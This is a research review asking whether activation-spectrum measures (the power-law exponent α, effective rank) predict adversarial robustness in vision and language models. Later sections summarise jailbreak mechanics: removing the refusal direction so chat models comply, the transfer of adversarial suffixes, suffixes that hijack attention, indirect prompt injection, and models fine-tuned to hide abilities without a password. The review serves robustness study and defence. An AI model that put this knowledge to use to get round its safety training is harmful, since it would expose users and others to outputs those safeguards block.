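Networks may also be more robust when the singular values of their weight matrices are more even. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) compared networks whose weight matrices were pushed towards high or low rank late in adversarial training. The high-rank networks were more accurate under attack than the low-rank ones and those with standard adversarial training. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) compared three optimisers, the procedures that update a network's weights. With Muon, the largest singular value in a layer was about 5 times the smallest,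 and SGD gave a similar ratio. With AdamW, the ratio grew to about 50, and the networks were less robust. This is only a correlation across three optimisers, which differ in many other ways.

Neither result implies that flatter activation spectra are safer. The activation spectrum depends on a layer's inputs as well as its weights, so a layer with perfectly even weights can still have a steep activation spectrum.

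### Whether the spectrum is the cause

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the spectrum. Nassar and colleagues and Gerum and colleagues come closest, because they chose a target spectrum and then measured robustness. They show that the penalties had an effect, but a penalty on α also changes the weights, and therefore the Jacobian and the features the network uses. In Gerum and colleagues' shallow networks, robustness increased with α, and generally also with the strength of the penalty. If only α mattered, two networks with the same α should be equally robust, regardless of the strength of the penalty.

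*Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2018), an older study with a better control, used a penalty that pushes a layer's activations into a small number of directions, which makes the spectrum much steeper. The study applied the penalty at two points in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under a 20-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 rose from 26.7% to 37.6%, without adversarial training.

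Sanyal and colleagues also built a network with a bottleneck, a layer that cannot use more than a set number of directions. It had the same limit on rank, in the same place, as the network trained with the penalty, but it was about as easy to fool as an ordinary network. Projecting an ordinary network's activations onto a few directions after training didn't help either. Low-dimensional activations were therefore not enough to make a network harder to fool. Sanyal and colleagues think the bottleneck interferes with learning because it can block useful gradients early in training, while the penalty doesn't.

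Their largest improvement is also doubtful. For a ResNet-50 under the same attack, the penalty seemed to raise accuracy from 31.0% to 78.5%. But when Sanyal and colleagues designed the perturbations on an ordinary network and transferred them to the penalised one, its accuracy was only 56.8%. With changes of up to 20 brightness levels, accuracy was 76.6% under the direct attack and 20.6% under the transferred one. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists the reverse as a sign that the network's gradients are a poor guide for the attack.

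Nassar et al. and Gerum et al. also relied on gradient attacks, so the same problem could have inflated their results. A reviewer of the Nassar et al. paper checked the spectral-penalty results for this problem and found no sign of it, partly because stronger attacks reduced accuracy to zero.

A fuller causal test would change the spectrum and measure robustness, then change robustness and measure the spectrum, in the same kind of network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) runs this kind of test in toy models, but for superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, instead of the spectrum. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, but the robust models were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. For α, the two directions were tested in different networks. Kong and colleagues'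 adversarial training steepened the spectra of large ImageNet networks, and Gerum and colleagues made small networks more robust with a penalty that steepened their spectra.

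## How fast the spectrum decays in language model activations

Activation spectra in language models also roughly follow a power law, and recent measurements of the exponent α range from about 0.6 to 1.3. α rises, falls and rises again during pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It changes again when developers turn the model into a chatbot. The researchers were studying training and did not attack the models, but their results still matter for jailbreaks because they show how many other things affect α.

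### A score from computer vision

The idea of judging a network by α comes from self-supervised vision, in which networks learn from images without labels. In *α-ReQ*, Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022) wanted a way to tell whether such a network had learned useful features without testing it on labelled tasks. They tried α because of the 1/n spectrum in mouse visual cortex. An earlier paper from the same group, *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, also cites Nassar and colleagues' result as a reason to expect robustness when α is near 1.

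Agrawal and colleagues supported the score with two theorems about training a linear readout on fixed activations. In the first, training time grows as N^α, where N is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, raising α from 1 to 1.5 makes training 100 times longer. The second gives an upper bound on the readout's error on new examples. The bound is proportional to the share of variance beyond a certain rank, so it rises as the spectrum gets flatter. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the share beyond the tenth direction is 23% when α = 1.5, 67% when α = 1 and 96% when α = 0.5. The best α should therefore be neither very large nor very small. Both theorems are about learning a new task, so they don't imply anything about small changes to the input.

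In nine networks trained on ImageNet, α was mostly below 1 in the middle layers of convolutional networks and mostly above 1 in those of vision transformers. It was close to 1 in the deepest layers of both. On a new set of images, the readout was more accurate the closer a layer's α was to 1, with a correlation of magnitude 0.922 on either side of 1. But accuracy also increased with depth, so depth could explain much of this correlation. When Arputharaj and colleagues compared label-free scores on their 260 vision models, the most reliable predictor of accuracy was intrinsic dimension rather than α. Intrinsic dimension uses the distances between nearest neighbours to estimate how many ways the activations vary locally.

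### Tokens, layers and ranks

Li and colleagues applied the score to language models. They measured the last token's hidden state at the last layer, which can depend on the whole text, and estimated that the method needs about 10,000 texts. They found the same overall pattern during training when they changed the number or length of the texts.

Estimating a spectrum from too few texts makes it look steeper than it is. Gerum and colleagues saw the same effect with small batches. If activations were Gaussian noise with a flat true spectrum in 4,096 dimensions, the largest measured eigenvalue would still be about ten times the smallest with the 15,000 texts that Li and colleagues used, and about 21 times the smallest with 10,000 texts.

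Liu and colleagues pooled activations from every token position in a deep layer. In their 36-layer models, the early and middle layers predicted training efficiency weakly or inconsistently, and the deepest layer they recorded predicted it most strongly. They fitted higher ranks in larger models because they think the top of the spectrum reflects features the model has already learned and the tail reflects those it hasn't, so the boundary should move to higher ranks as models learn more.

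*Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) skips the top of the spectrum in image networks for a similar reason. When a network has learned ten categories, the leading eigenvalues mostly reflect the differences between the category averages, so the fit starts at rank 11. The paper treats slopes as comparable only when they are fitted over the same range of ranks. Li and colleagues don't state which ranks they fitted, so comparing their exponents with anyone else's is risky.

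### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues measured the spectrum at many points during the training of OLMo-2 and Pythia, two families of open models with publicly released intermediate checkpoints. The loss fell steadily, but the spectrum went through three phases.

In the first phase, while the learning rate was still increasing, the variance collapsed into a few directions and the spectrum became steeper. An OLMo-2 model from this phase produced repetitive text that had little to do with the prompt. In the second phase, the spectrum became flatter and effective rank grew two- to threefold. Towards the end of this phase, the Pythia models' predictions matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training data most closely. In the third phase, the spectrum became steeper again, and the models got much better at answering factual questions.

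The pattern appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in both the middle layers and the last layer. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) saw the same expansion and compression in models with 254 million parameters that they trained on about 100 billion tokens.

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a simple linear model that learns to classify inputs, much as a language model predicts tokens. The model learns the common classes first and spreads them apart, which flattens the spectrum. When it learns the rare classes later, no unused directions are left. These classes have to share existing directions, and the strongest directions grow fastest, so the spectrum becomes steeper. The final compression disappeared when all classes were equally common or when the model had enough dimensions for every class. This suggests that much of the change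 in α comes from unequal token frequencies and limited width, which have no obvious connection to adversarial robustness.

Steeper spectra were associated with better performance. Across the checkpoints of each Pythia model with at least 1 billion parameters, α correlated with accuracy on science questions at between 0.67 and 0.84. For the smaller OLMo-2 model, the correlation was 0.54. But α and accuracy both increase late in training, so the correlation doesn't show that a steeper spectrum helps. Liu and colleagues found that flatter spectra early in training were associated with faster learning, so even for ordinary performance there is no general rule about whether steeper or flatter spectra are better.

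### From base model to chatbot

Li and colleagues also tracked the spectrum of Tülu 3.1, a chatbot built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, through three stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it to favour the better of two responses. Both stages made the spectrum flatter. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, made it steeper. This stage rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

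The last stage also seemed to make the model's answers less varied. On a set of competition maths problems, the final model solved more than the DPO model when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256.

These results complicate the idea that steeper spectra are safer. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the two stages that flattened Tülu's spectrum. A comparison of models from different stages could therefore link flatter spectra to more refusals only because the flatter models have had safety training. Li and colleagues didn't measure refusals, so this is a guess.

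They do report that supervised fine-tuning and DPO reduce "out-of-distribution robustness", but they mean robustness to a change of dataset. In their main test, they fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with an assistant. They measured the loss on held-out Anthropic-HH conversations and on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions. With more pretraining, the loss on Anthropic-HH kept falling, while the loss on AlpacaFarm levelled off or rose slightly.

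In a second test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on Anthropic-HH and another on AlpacaFarm, and a language model judged which gave better answers to AlpacaFarm-style instructions. The Anthropic-HH copy won 14% of the time at an earlier checkpoint and 9% at a later one. They take this as a sign that heavily pretrained models are more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. Effective rank rose over the same checkpoints, but so did the amount of pretraining, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the spectrum. The test also included no instructions written to get past a model's safety training.

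### Exponents above and below 1

Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) report the highest recent values in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, where they measured activation exponents of about 1.2 to 1.3. Their optimiser averages gradients over a longer and longer history as training continues, and a setting called κ controls how much this average influences each update. In a simplified theoretical model, the best value of κ is 1/α. Their transformers trained best with κ between about 0.75 and 0.85, which corresponds to α between 1.18 and 1.33. They note that this range is consistent with the exponents they measured.

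Those values aren't typical of their trained models. α increased with depth and decreased during training. Exponents above 1 occurred mainly in deep layers before any training, and α was often below 1 after training or in shallower layers. Liu and colleagues' values, from early in training, were between about 0.6 and 1.0.

The drop in α during training is compatible with Li and colleagues' three phases, because Ferbach and colleagues measured the spectrum only before and after training, and α could have risen and fallen several times in between. The drop also means that an untrained transformer can have a steep spectrum, as the ResNet-50 with random weights did.

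Many trained layers therefore seem to fall below the theorem's threshold, which is slightly above 1 for inputs as varied as text. But at the width of these layers, falling below it hardly limits how smooth the response can be.

### When a straight line fits badly

Fitting a line to a spectrum gives a slope even when the spectrum isn't a power law. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) argue that the quality of the fit is more informative than the exponent. They wanted to find the layer of a text model with the most useful features, without using labels. Their score adds four terms: effective rank, a measure of stability, a mild preference for layers about four fifths of the way through the network, and a term for how badly a power law fits.

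The score thus favours layers with a poor fit. In 383 tests on encoders (models such as BERT that read a whole text at once), the layer selected with this score performed 1.20 percentage points better on average than the last layer. Without the fit term, the gain fell to 0.72 points. Batra and colleagues conclude that fit quality predicts a layer's usefulness better than how close α is to 1 does.

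Their main ablations show that the fit term helps, but none replaces it with α, so they don't establish which predicts better. The gain from the score was also just 0.11 points for decoder-only models, the type behind chatbots.

If the most useful layers tend to fit a power law worst, α may be least meaningful for those layers. No single exponent described the mouse recordings either.

### Outliers and quiet directions

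In the layer of Qwen3-0.6B that Wang measured, a few enormous activations dominated the variance. Effective rank and α respond very differently to such outliers, which Batra and colleagues call rogue dimensions.

To see how differently, take a layer with 4,096 dimensions and an exact 1/n spectrum, and increase the variance of the top direction alone:

| Increase in the top direction's variance | Its share of all variance | α, fitted to all ranks | Effective rank from eigenvalues | Effective rank from singular values |
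|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 1.00 | about 430 | about 3,140 |
| 10 times | 56% | 1.00 | 34 | about 2,940 |
| 100 times | 93% | 1.01 | 2.1 | about 2,290 |
| 1,000 times | 99% | 1.01 | 1.1 | about 1,040 |

Effective rank from eigenvalues falls from about 430 to almost 1, but α barely changes, because the top direction is only one of the 4,096 points in the fit. If the fit started at rank 10, α wouldn't change at all. So evidence that effective rank predicts jailbreaks wouldn't be evidence that α does. And if outliers affect robustness in language models, as they seemed to in the small vision transformer that Fahradyan and colleagues tested, α might not reflect the effect at all.

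Neither measure shows which directions the model actually uses. Li and colleagues' test on Pythia-1B, which removed the highest-variance directions or kept only those, had similar results in larger models and with the top 50 directions. The scores are again for accuracy on four-option science questions:

| Model | All directions | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed |
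|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.225 | 0.318 | 0.849 | 0.835 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.202 | 0.327 | 0.893 | 0.906 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.308 | 0.966 | 0.970 |

With only the top 50 directions, the models did little better than guessing. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and α = 1, those 50 would hold about half the variance. At least on this task, the models rely mostly on directions with little variance, and an attacker might exploit those directions.

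### One model, many spectra

There is also a mathematical problem with using α to predict behaviour. Whitening a layer needn't change a network's output, because the next layer's weights can compensate, and the same is true of changing the spectrum to almost any other shape. Suppose a matrix V turns an input x into an activation vector h = Vx, and the next matrix W reads h. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace V with AV and W with WA⁻¹:

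(WA⁻¹)(AV)x = WVx

The activation vector is now Ah, and its covariance has changed from Σ to AΣAᵀ. If Σ = UΛUᵀ, where Λ contains the eigenvalues and none of them is zero, we can choose

A = T^(1/2) Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ

where T is a diagonal matrix containing any positive eigenvalues we like. The new covariance is then exactly T.

Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 only requires A to stretch the k-th direction by k^(1/4), which is at most a factor of 8 in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. The edited model would respond to every prompt exactly as before, so every jailbreak would work just as often.

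Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, make a related argument about the spectra of weights. Their simplest example multiplies one weight matrix by a constant and divides the next by the same constant, which leaves the exponent unchanged because it scales all of a matrix's eigenvalues equally. They therefore turned to layers that they could reset to their initial values without much effect on the network. In 100 small networks trained to recognise digits, resetting certain layers often left accuracy high but moved the weight exponent far outside the range that supposedly indicates good training. They reached the same conclusion after replacing the weights of single layers in larger models, including GPT-2, with random values. These experiments don't carry over directly to activation spectra, which also depend on a layer's inputs.

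How far the argument applies to activations depends on what lies between the two matrices. In a standard attention layer, each head takes a weighted average of value vectors and multiplies it by an output matrix. The averaging doesn't prevent the substitution, so the value vectors can have any spectrum. A ReLU between the matrices allows only substitutions that reorder the units or multiply each by a positive number. These can still change the spectrum, but they can't produce every possible one.

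The choice of A is more constrained for hidden states, because every layer adds its output to the same running vector and A therefore has to be the same throughout the network. Many models also normalise the hidden state before each layer uses it, often with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root-mean-square of its entries. With RMSNorm, the output stays the same for every possible hidden state only if A is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with an overall change of scale. These transformations leave α unchanged, so the exact argument fails for hidden states in models that use RMSNorm.

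LayerNorm, which the Pythia models use, first subtracts the average of the entries, which discards whatever the hidden state contains along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). We could therefore edit the model to add a huge, varying amount along that direction without affecting its output. This would create an outlier like the one in the table above, which would sharply reduce the effective rank but barely change α.

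A larger gap comes after the final normalisation, when the model multiplies each entry by a learned factor before calculating token probabilities. If the model uses separate matrices to embed input tokens and produce outputs, we can multiply one of these factors by 10 and divide the matching column of the output matrix by 10. This changes the spectrum after the learned scaling but not the probabilities. So α can depend on whether researchers measure the last layer before or after that scaling.

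Models that predict text equally well can have different spectra if they are trained differently. Liu and colleagues found this when they varied the batch size and compared runs at the same loss. Models trained in similar ways may well have similar spectra.

Cheng and colleagues trained two models on artificial data before ordinary text, one on logical derivations and the other on sequences of nested brackets. Both ended with a perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) of 11.074, but the model trained on derivations had a steeper spectrum in its middle and upper layers. When the researchers removed 40% of the weights, it lost 14.4% of its accuracy on a set of language tasks, compared with 22.0% for the other. The experiment tested robustness to removing weights, not to adversarial attacks, and used a single training run of each kind.

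The random seed seems to affect the spectrum less than batch size does. When Liu and colleagues repeated one run with different seeds, the spectra were much closer to one another than to those from other batch sizes.

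## How jailbreaks and adversarial suffixes act on activations

Researchers have also recorded how language models' activations change under attack, though without fitting α. Their results suggest that attacks on text mostly exploit a different kind of sensitivity from the one in the theorem. The attacks make large changes to the input and seem to work mainly by moving activations along a few directions related to refusal. Those directions may contribute very little to a spectrum computed from ordinary text.

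### Text has no arbitrarily small changes

The theorem describes what happens to a response as the change in the input shrinks towards zero, but replacing a token can't change the input by an arbitrarily small amount. Each token enters the model as an embedding, a learned vector, and replacing the token swaps one fixed vector for another. If each swap covers a distance of 1, an attack that replaces 20 tokens moves the input by √20, or about 4.5.

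If the slope of the response is at most L everywhere, this attack can change the response by at most 4.5L. That limit isn't much use because 4.5 is 71% of the distance between two 40-token prompts with no tokens in common, which is √40, or about 6.3. By comparison, one of Kong and colleagues' attacks on images could change each pixel by at most a quarter of a brightness level. If the pixels of two unrelated photographs typically differ by 64 levels, that attack covers at most 0.4% of the distance between them.

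A chatbot also has to respond very differently to some prompts that are almost the same. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) used ChatGPT to rewrite harmful questions as harmless ones while keeping most of the words and the sentence structure. The activations of the chatbots studied still separated the two sets. If changing a single token can turn a harmless question into a harmful one, the response must be able to go from compliance to refusal over a distance of 1. Any slope limit that allows this also allows a 20-token attack to change the response by more than four times as much. Image classifiers don't have this problem, because no invisible change to a photograph should change its label.

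The theory fits better when the input can vary continuously. Instead of replacing 20 tokens, a researcher with access to a model's internals can shift each of their embeddings by 0.01, and this moves the whole input by only 0.045. Ordinary chatbot users can't do this, but they can make small changes to an image if the model accepts images.

It isn't clear how such changes would affect refusal. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that both safe and unsafe images produce activations with a large component along the refusal direction. Subtracting the average image activation restored the difference between safe and unsafe images. An offset shared by every image adds nothing to a spectrum computed from images alone, but in a dataset that mixes images with text, it would add variance along the refusal direction that is unrelated to safety.

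### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave this direction its usual definition. They ran a model on harmful and harmless requests, recorded the hidden states at one layer just after the request, and took the difference between the averages:

r = (mean hidden state for harmful requests) − (mean hidden state for harmless requests)

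Removing the component of the hidden states along the direction r made chat models comply with harmful requests, and adding r made them refuse harmless ones. One direction out of several thousand was therefore enough to control whether a model refused.

More than one direction can control refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one dimension is enough to control refusals that come from safety training, but that several different directions work about equally well. For refusals in more general contexts, even five dimensions missed much of the variation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them had largely the same effect.

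*Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed one direction at a time from six models. In four of them, removing at least one of the directions clearly reduced refusals of harmful requests. The most effective direction to remove was the refusal direction for Qwen and SOLAR, but for Llama it was the top principal component of a set of prompts, half of them harmful. So there may be no single direction to look for in every model, but refusal seems to depend on a small number of directions.

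### Ten thousand suffixes per model

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested how movement along the refusal direction relates to successful attacks. For each of four chat models, they generated 100 adversarial suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't designed for, making 990,000 attempts per model. A language model judged the responses, and in a check its judgments matched human ones 98.65% of the time.

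They compared success with three quantities. The first is the request's alignment with the refusal direction before the suffix is added. The "push" is how much the suffix reduces that alignment, and the "orthogonal shift" is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions combined. The table gives the regression coefficients, which are changes in the log-odds of success for an increase of one standard deviation:

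| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, on its own | 0.31 (not significant) | −1.54 | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Push, on its own | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Orthogonal shift, on its own | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Alignment, all three together | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Push, all three together | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
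| Orthogonal shift, all three together | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

The push predicted success in every model. When it was the only predictor, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 in Llama 3.2 and 35 in Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one predicted success only weakly.

The study's summary says that requests less aligned with the refusal direction are easier to jailbreak, but the support for this is more mixed. On its own, alignment was a significant predictor only for Vicuna. It became significant for Qwen and Llama 2 only when the regression also included the other two quantities. This makes sense if what matters is where the activation ends up, since

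alignment with the suffix = alignment without it − push

If two requests receive the same push, the one that starts with higher alignment also ends with higher alignment. But if strongly aligned requests tend to receive larger pushes, the two effects can cancel out, and the starting alignment alone will predict little.

The orthogonal shift is the more important result for the spectrum because smoothness concerns how far the whole response moves, and nearly all the directions it can move in are orthogonal to refusal. On its own, a larger orthogonal shift went with more success in all four models, although the effect in Vicuna was tiny. Once the regression included the push away from refusal, the effect was small in most models, and in two of them a larger shift went with less success. How far a suffix moves the activations therefore matters much less than whether it moves them away from refusal.

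### Other kinds of jailbreak

These suffixes are meaningless strings, but jailbreaks written in ordinary language seem to have a similar effect. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed that successful attacks move the representation of a harmful prompt towards those of harmless prompts. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested a similar idea on 25 types of jailbreak, including role-play, translation and optimised suffixes, in four chat models. They computed a harmfulness direction from the harmful questions and their harmless rewrites, in much the same way as the refusal direction. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks made the activations at the end of the prompt clearly less similar to this direction, though the reduction was much smaller in MPT 7B.

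How much a type of jailbreak reduced the harmfulness signal didn't correspond to how often it succeeded. Jailbreaks that hid the request among poetry-writing tasks reduced the signal more than most, but they succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. One persona jailbreak reduced the signal less but succeeded 97% of the time on Qwen1.5 14B. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery suggest that a model may sometimes represent a request as harmful and comply anyway, because its training to follow instructions outweighs its training to refuse.

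This comparison includes only successful attempts, so we can't tell from it whether successful jailbreaks of a given type cause a larger reduction than failed ones. The suffix study included failed attempts, and the size of the push was clearly related to whether an attempt succeeded.

Different types of jailbreak also changed the activations in similar ways. For each type, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery averaged the change it made to the activations. The resulting vectors mostly had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas unrelated vectors with thousands of entries would have similarities close to 0. Subtracting one type's vector from the activations blocked most successful jailbreaks of the other types too. On examples that had all worked before, the average success rate fell to 14% or less, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector. Since the random vector had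 the same length, the direction of the change again mattered more than its size.

### Suffixes that crowd out the request

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied how suffixes produce this effect. They mainly used Gemma2-2B, a small chat model, and 1,200 suffixes, each designed for a single harmful request. Some suffixes worked on almost no other requests, while the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

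Chat models add a few template tokens after the user's message to mark where the reply begins. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked these tokens from attending to the suffix, previously successful jailbreaks consistently failed. In the opposite test, they replaced the attention outputs at the template tokens in failed attempts with those from a successful one, and this change alone made most of the failed attempts succeed.

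They then calculated what fraction of the attention output at the last template token came from each part of the prompt. In some layers, nearly all of it came from the suffix and almost none from the harmful request. Optimised suffixes contributed at least 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks.

More universal suffixes, meaning those that worked on more requests, also dominated more, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The relationship held even when dominance was measured only in attempts that the model refused, so it isn't just a consequence of the jailbreak succeeding.

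Reducing this dominance also worked as a defence. Ben-Tov and colleagues scaled down the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens to a tenth of their size. On a test set where attacks had succeeded about 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% in Gemma2, 16% in Qwen2.5 and 24% in Llama 3.1. Scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most about two percentage points.

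An adversarial suffix is a large part of the prompt, and the model builds its reply mostly from the suffix instead of the request. An adversarial image, by contrast, works through a tiny change that the network amplifies until it alters the answer. A smoother model, which is less sensitive to small changes, could therefore still be vulnerable to a suffix that replaces most of the information reaching the last token. However, the evidence comes from one family of optimised suffixes, and handwritten jailbreaks didn't dominate that information to the same extent.

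### The shape of activations under attack

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, studied whole sets of activations, which brings their work closer to a study of the spectrum. They used six models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their main attack was indirect prompt injection, in which a document the model reads contains hidden instructions. They also fine-tuned two models to hide their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Neither method is a jailbreak in the usual sense, although some of the hidden instructions came from jailbreak benchmarks.

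The study used persistent homology, which treats each activation as a point and connects points that are less than some distance apart. As this distance grows, separate clusters merge, and loops appear and then fill in. With injected instructions, clusters generally merged at larger distances, and there were fewer loops, which appeared later and lasted longer. So the activations were more spread out but had a simpler overall shape. The pattern held in most layers of all six models, with some exceptions in the last layer and in the largest model.

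A classifier using these features told normal and attacked activations apart with perfect accuracy. But each example it classified was a set of 4,096 activations, so this doesn't show that it could recognise a single malicious prompt. Simple linear classifiers could do that almost perfectly from individual activations in most of the layers tested.

Fay and colleagues also computed a measure based on eigenvalues. For each prompt they took the change in activation relative to a baseline, found its 30 nearest neighbours, ran PCA on them and calculated

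(λ₂ + λ₃ + …) / λ₁

A higher value means the first direction dominates the neighbourhood's spectrum less. If these local spectra followed exact power laws, the ratio would be about 3 at α = 1 and 1.2 at α = 1.5.

In the middle layers, the ratio was higher than normal when the model carried out the injected instructions and lower when it refused them. It was also higher than normal when the model ignored them. The first two results fit the idea that steeper spectra are safer, but the third doesn't, because the attack failed in those cases too. The ratio therefore seems to reflect whether the model refuses rather than whether the attack works. It also describes small groups of similar inputs to one model, so it can't show whether a model with a steeper spectrum overall is harder to attack.

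### How much of the variance concerns refusal

If refusal depends on a few directions, changes along them could easily leave α almost the same. Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions has an exact 1/n spectrum, and the refusal direction is the thousandth principal direction, which holds about 0.01% of the variance. Doubling the variance along it would change α by only about 0.0001, far less than choosing a different range of ranks to fit would.

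Nobody seems to have published the share of ordinary-text variance that lies along the refusal direction. Lee and colleagues come fairly close. They looked for directions with much more variance in a chat model than in its base model, and in five of eight models the refusal direction lay within 20 degrees of the space spanned by the top five such directions. But half of their prompts were harmful requests, which makes the difference between harmful and harmless prompts a major source of variance.

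Their figures let us estimate how much this matters. In four main models, the average harmful and harmless prompts were about three standard deviations apart along the leading direction. If a fraction p of the inputs are harmful, the difference between the two groups adds a variance of

p(1 − p) × 3²

in units of the variance within each group. With p = 0.5 this is 2.25, or 69% of all the variance along that direction. With one harmful request in a thousand it is 0.009, or less than 1%. Ordinary web text contains few requests of any kind, so a spectrum computed from it would reflect the distinction even less.

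*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) measured variance only among refused prompts. The leading component accounted for a larger share of the variance among harmful requests than among harmless requests that the model wrongly refused. This describes how refusals differ from one another, not how much of the variance in ordinary text concerns refusal.

Evidence about other directions suggests that important ones often have little variance. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) examined directions for word-level concepts, such as verb forms and the relation between a country and its language. In 13 of 17 models, these directions lay further into the low-variance tail of the spectrum than random directions did. This was the spectrum of the output matrix, which converts hidden states into token scores, so the result might not hold for activation spectra. *Function Lives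 Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) did use activations, and found across six models that a direction's variance didn't predict whether the model needed it for next-token prediction.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) compared variance with sensitivity more directly, using PCA on activations from 2,000 passages of ordinary text. The high-variance directions differed from those in which steering the model has the most sharply curved effect. The comparison covered only sentiment, at one layer of one Qwen model, and no similar comparison seems to exist for refusal. If refusal turned out to be a low-variance direction, a chatbot would resemble the two-coordinate example on the circle, where the decision depended on a coordinate that had little effect on the spectrum.

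*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that, on harmless prompts, attention components tended to add vectors that were either perpendicular to the refusal direction or pointed against it. Perpendicular vectors add no variance along that direction, but the opposing ones could if their size varied from prompt to prompt.

### Whether the overall spectrum could still matter

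There is still a reasonable argument for α. The push is part of the total movement of the activations, and because the remaining movement is perpendicular to it,

(total movement)² = (push)² + (orthogonal shift)²

when all three are in the same units. An activation that barely moves can't move far away from refusal. If models with steeper spectra moved less under every kind of change to the prompt, they would also tend to receive smaller pushes, even if the refusal direction had almost no variance on ordinary text.

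Any movement that overlaps with the refusal direction seems to affect attack success. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examined vectors that developers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The more closely a vector aligned with the refusal direction, the less it raised attack success, with correlations between −0.78 and −0.96. In 4,096 dimensions, a movement in a random direction typically has 1/64 of its length along any given direction. So if a model's activations move twice as far in general, they would also move twice as far away from refusal by chance.

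The suffixes in these studies came from a search for strings that produce compliance, and such a search can find changes in activations that overlap with refusal much more than random changes do. Ben-Tov and colleagues' suffixes also dominated the template tokens far more than ordinary additions to a prompt did, so attacks can push activations well outside the range seen on ordinary text. A spectrum is normally computed from activations within that range.

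The theorem sets no upper limit on the slope, so the argument for α needs evidence that steeper spectra correlate with smaller pushes in practice.

None of the attack studies can provide that evidence. A model's α on ordinary text doesn't depend on the suffix added to a prompt, so α can't explain why one suffix works and another doesn't. It could only help explain why some models are easier to attack than others. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found large differences between models, with attacks transferring between requests much more often in Qwen than in Llama 3.2. But they tested only four models, which differed in size, architecture and safety training. Even if someone measured α in all four and it ranked them perfectly by vulnerability, a random ranking would do the same 1 time in 24.

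## Which internal measurements predict attack success in language models

No published study seems to have tested whether α or effective rank predicts attack success, either across language models or across checkpoints of one model. Some studies relate other properties of activations or weights to robustness, but they cover few models or don't use jailbreaks. Others predict which prompts will succeed against a given model, rather than which models are easier to attack. The largest attempt to predict differences between models covered 79 models and used only their written responses. A direct test of α is feasible but would probably need more than a hundred models.

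### Pythia during pretraining

Fahradyan and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They studied vision transformers and also followed the Pythia language models through pretraining. At each checkpoint, they recorded the three largest activations in each token's hidden state and measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly under attack. The attack slightly shifted the tokens' embeddings without replacing any tokens, so it fits the theorem's idea of a small change better than a jailbreak does.

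In Pythia-1.4B, the largest activations and the accuracy under attack rose together, and models of other sizes showed the same trend. Local complexity, the number of neurons that switch on or off within a small neighbourhood of an input, fell at the same time. To estimate it, the researchers placed 24 points around the input, 0.005 away in both directions along 12 perpendicular axes, passed them through the network, and counted the neurons that were on for some points and off for others.

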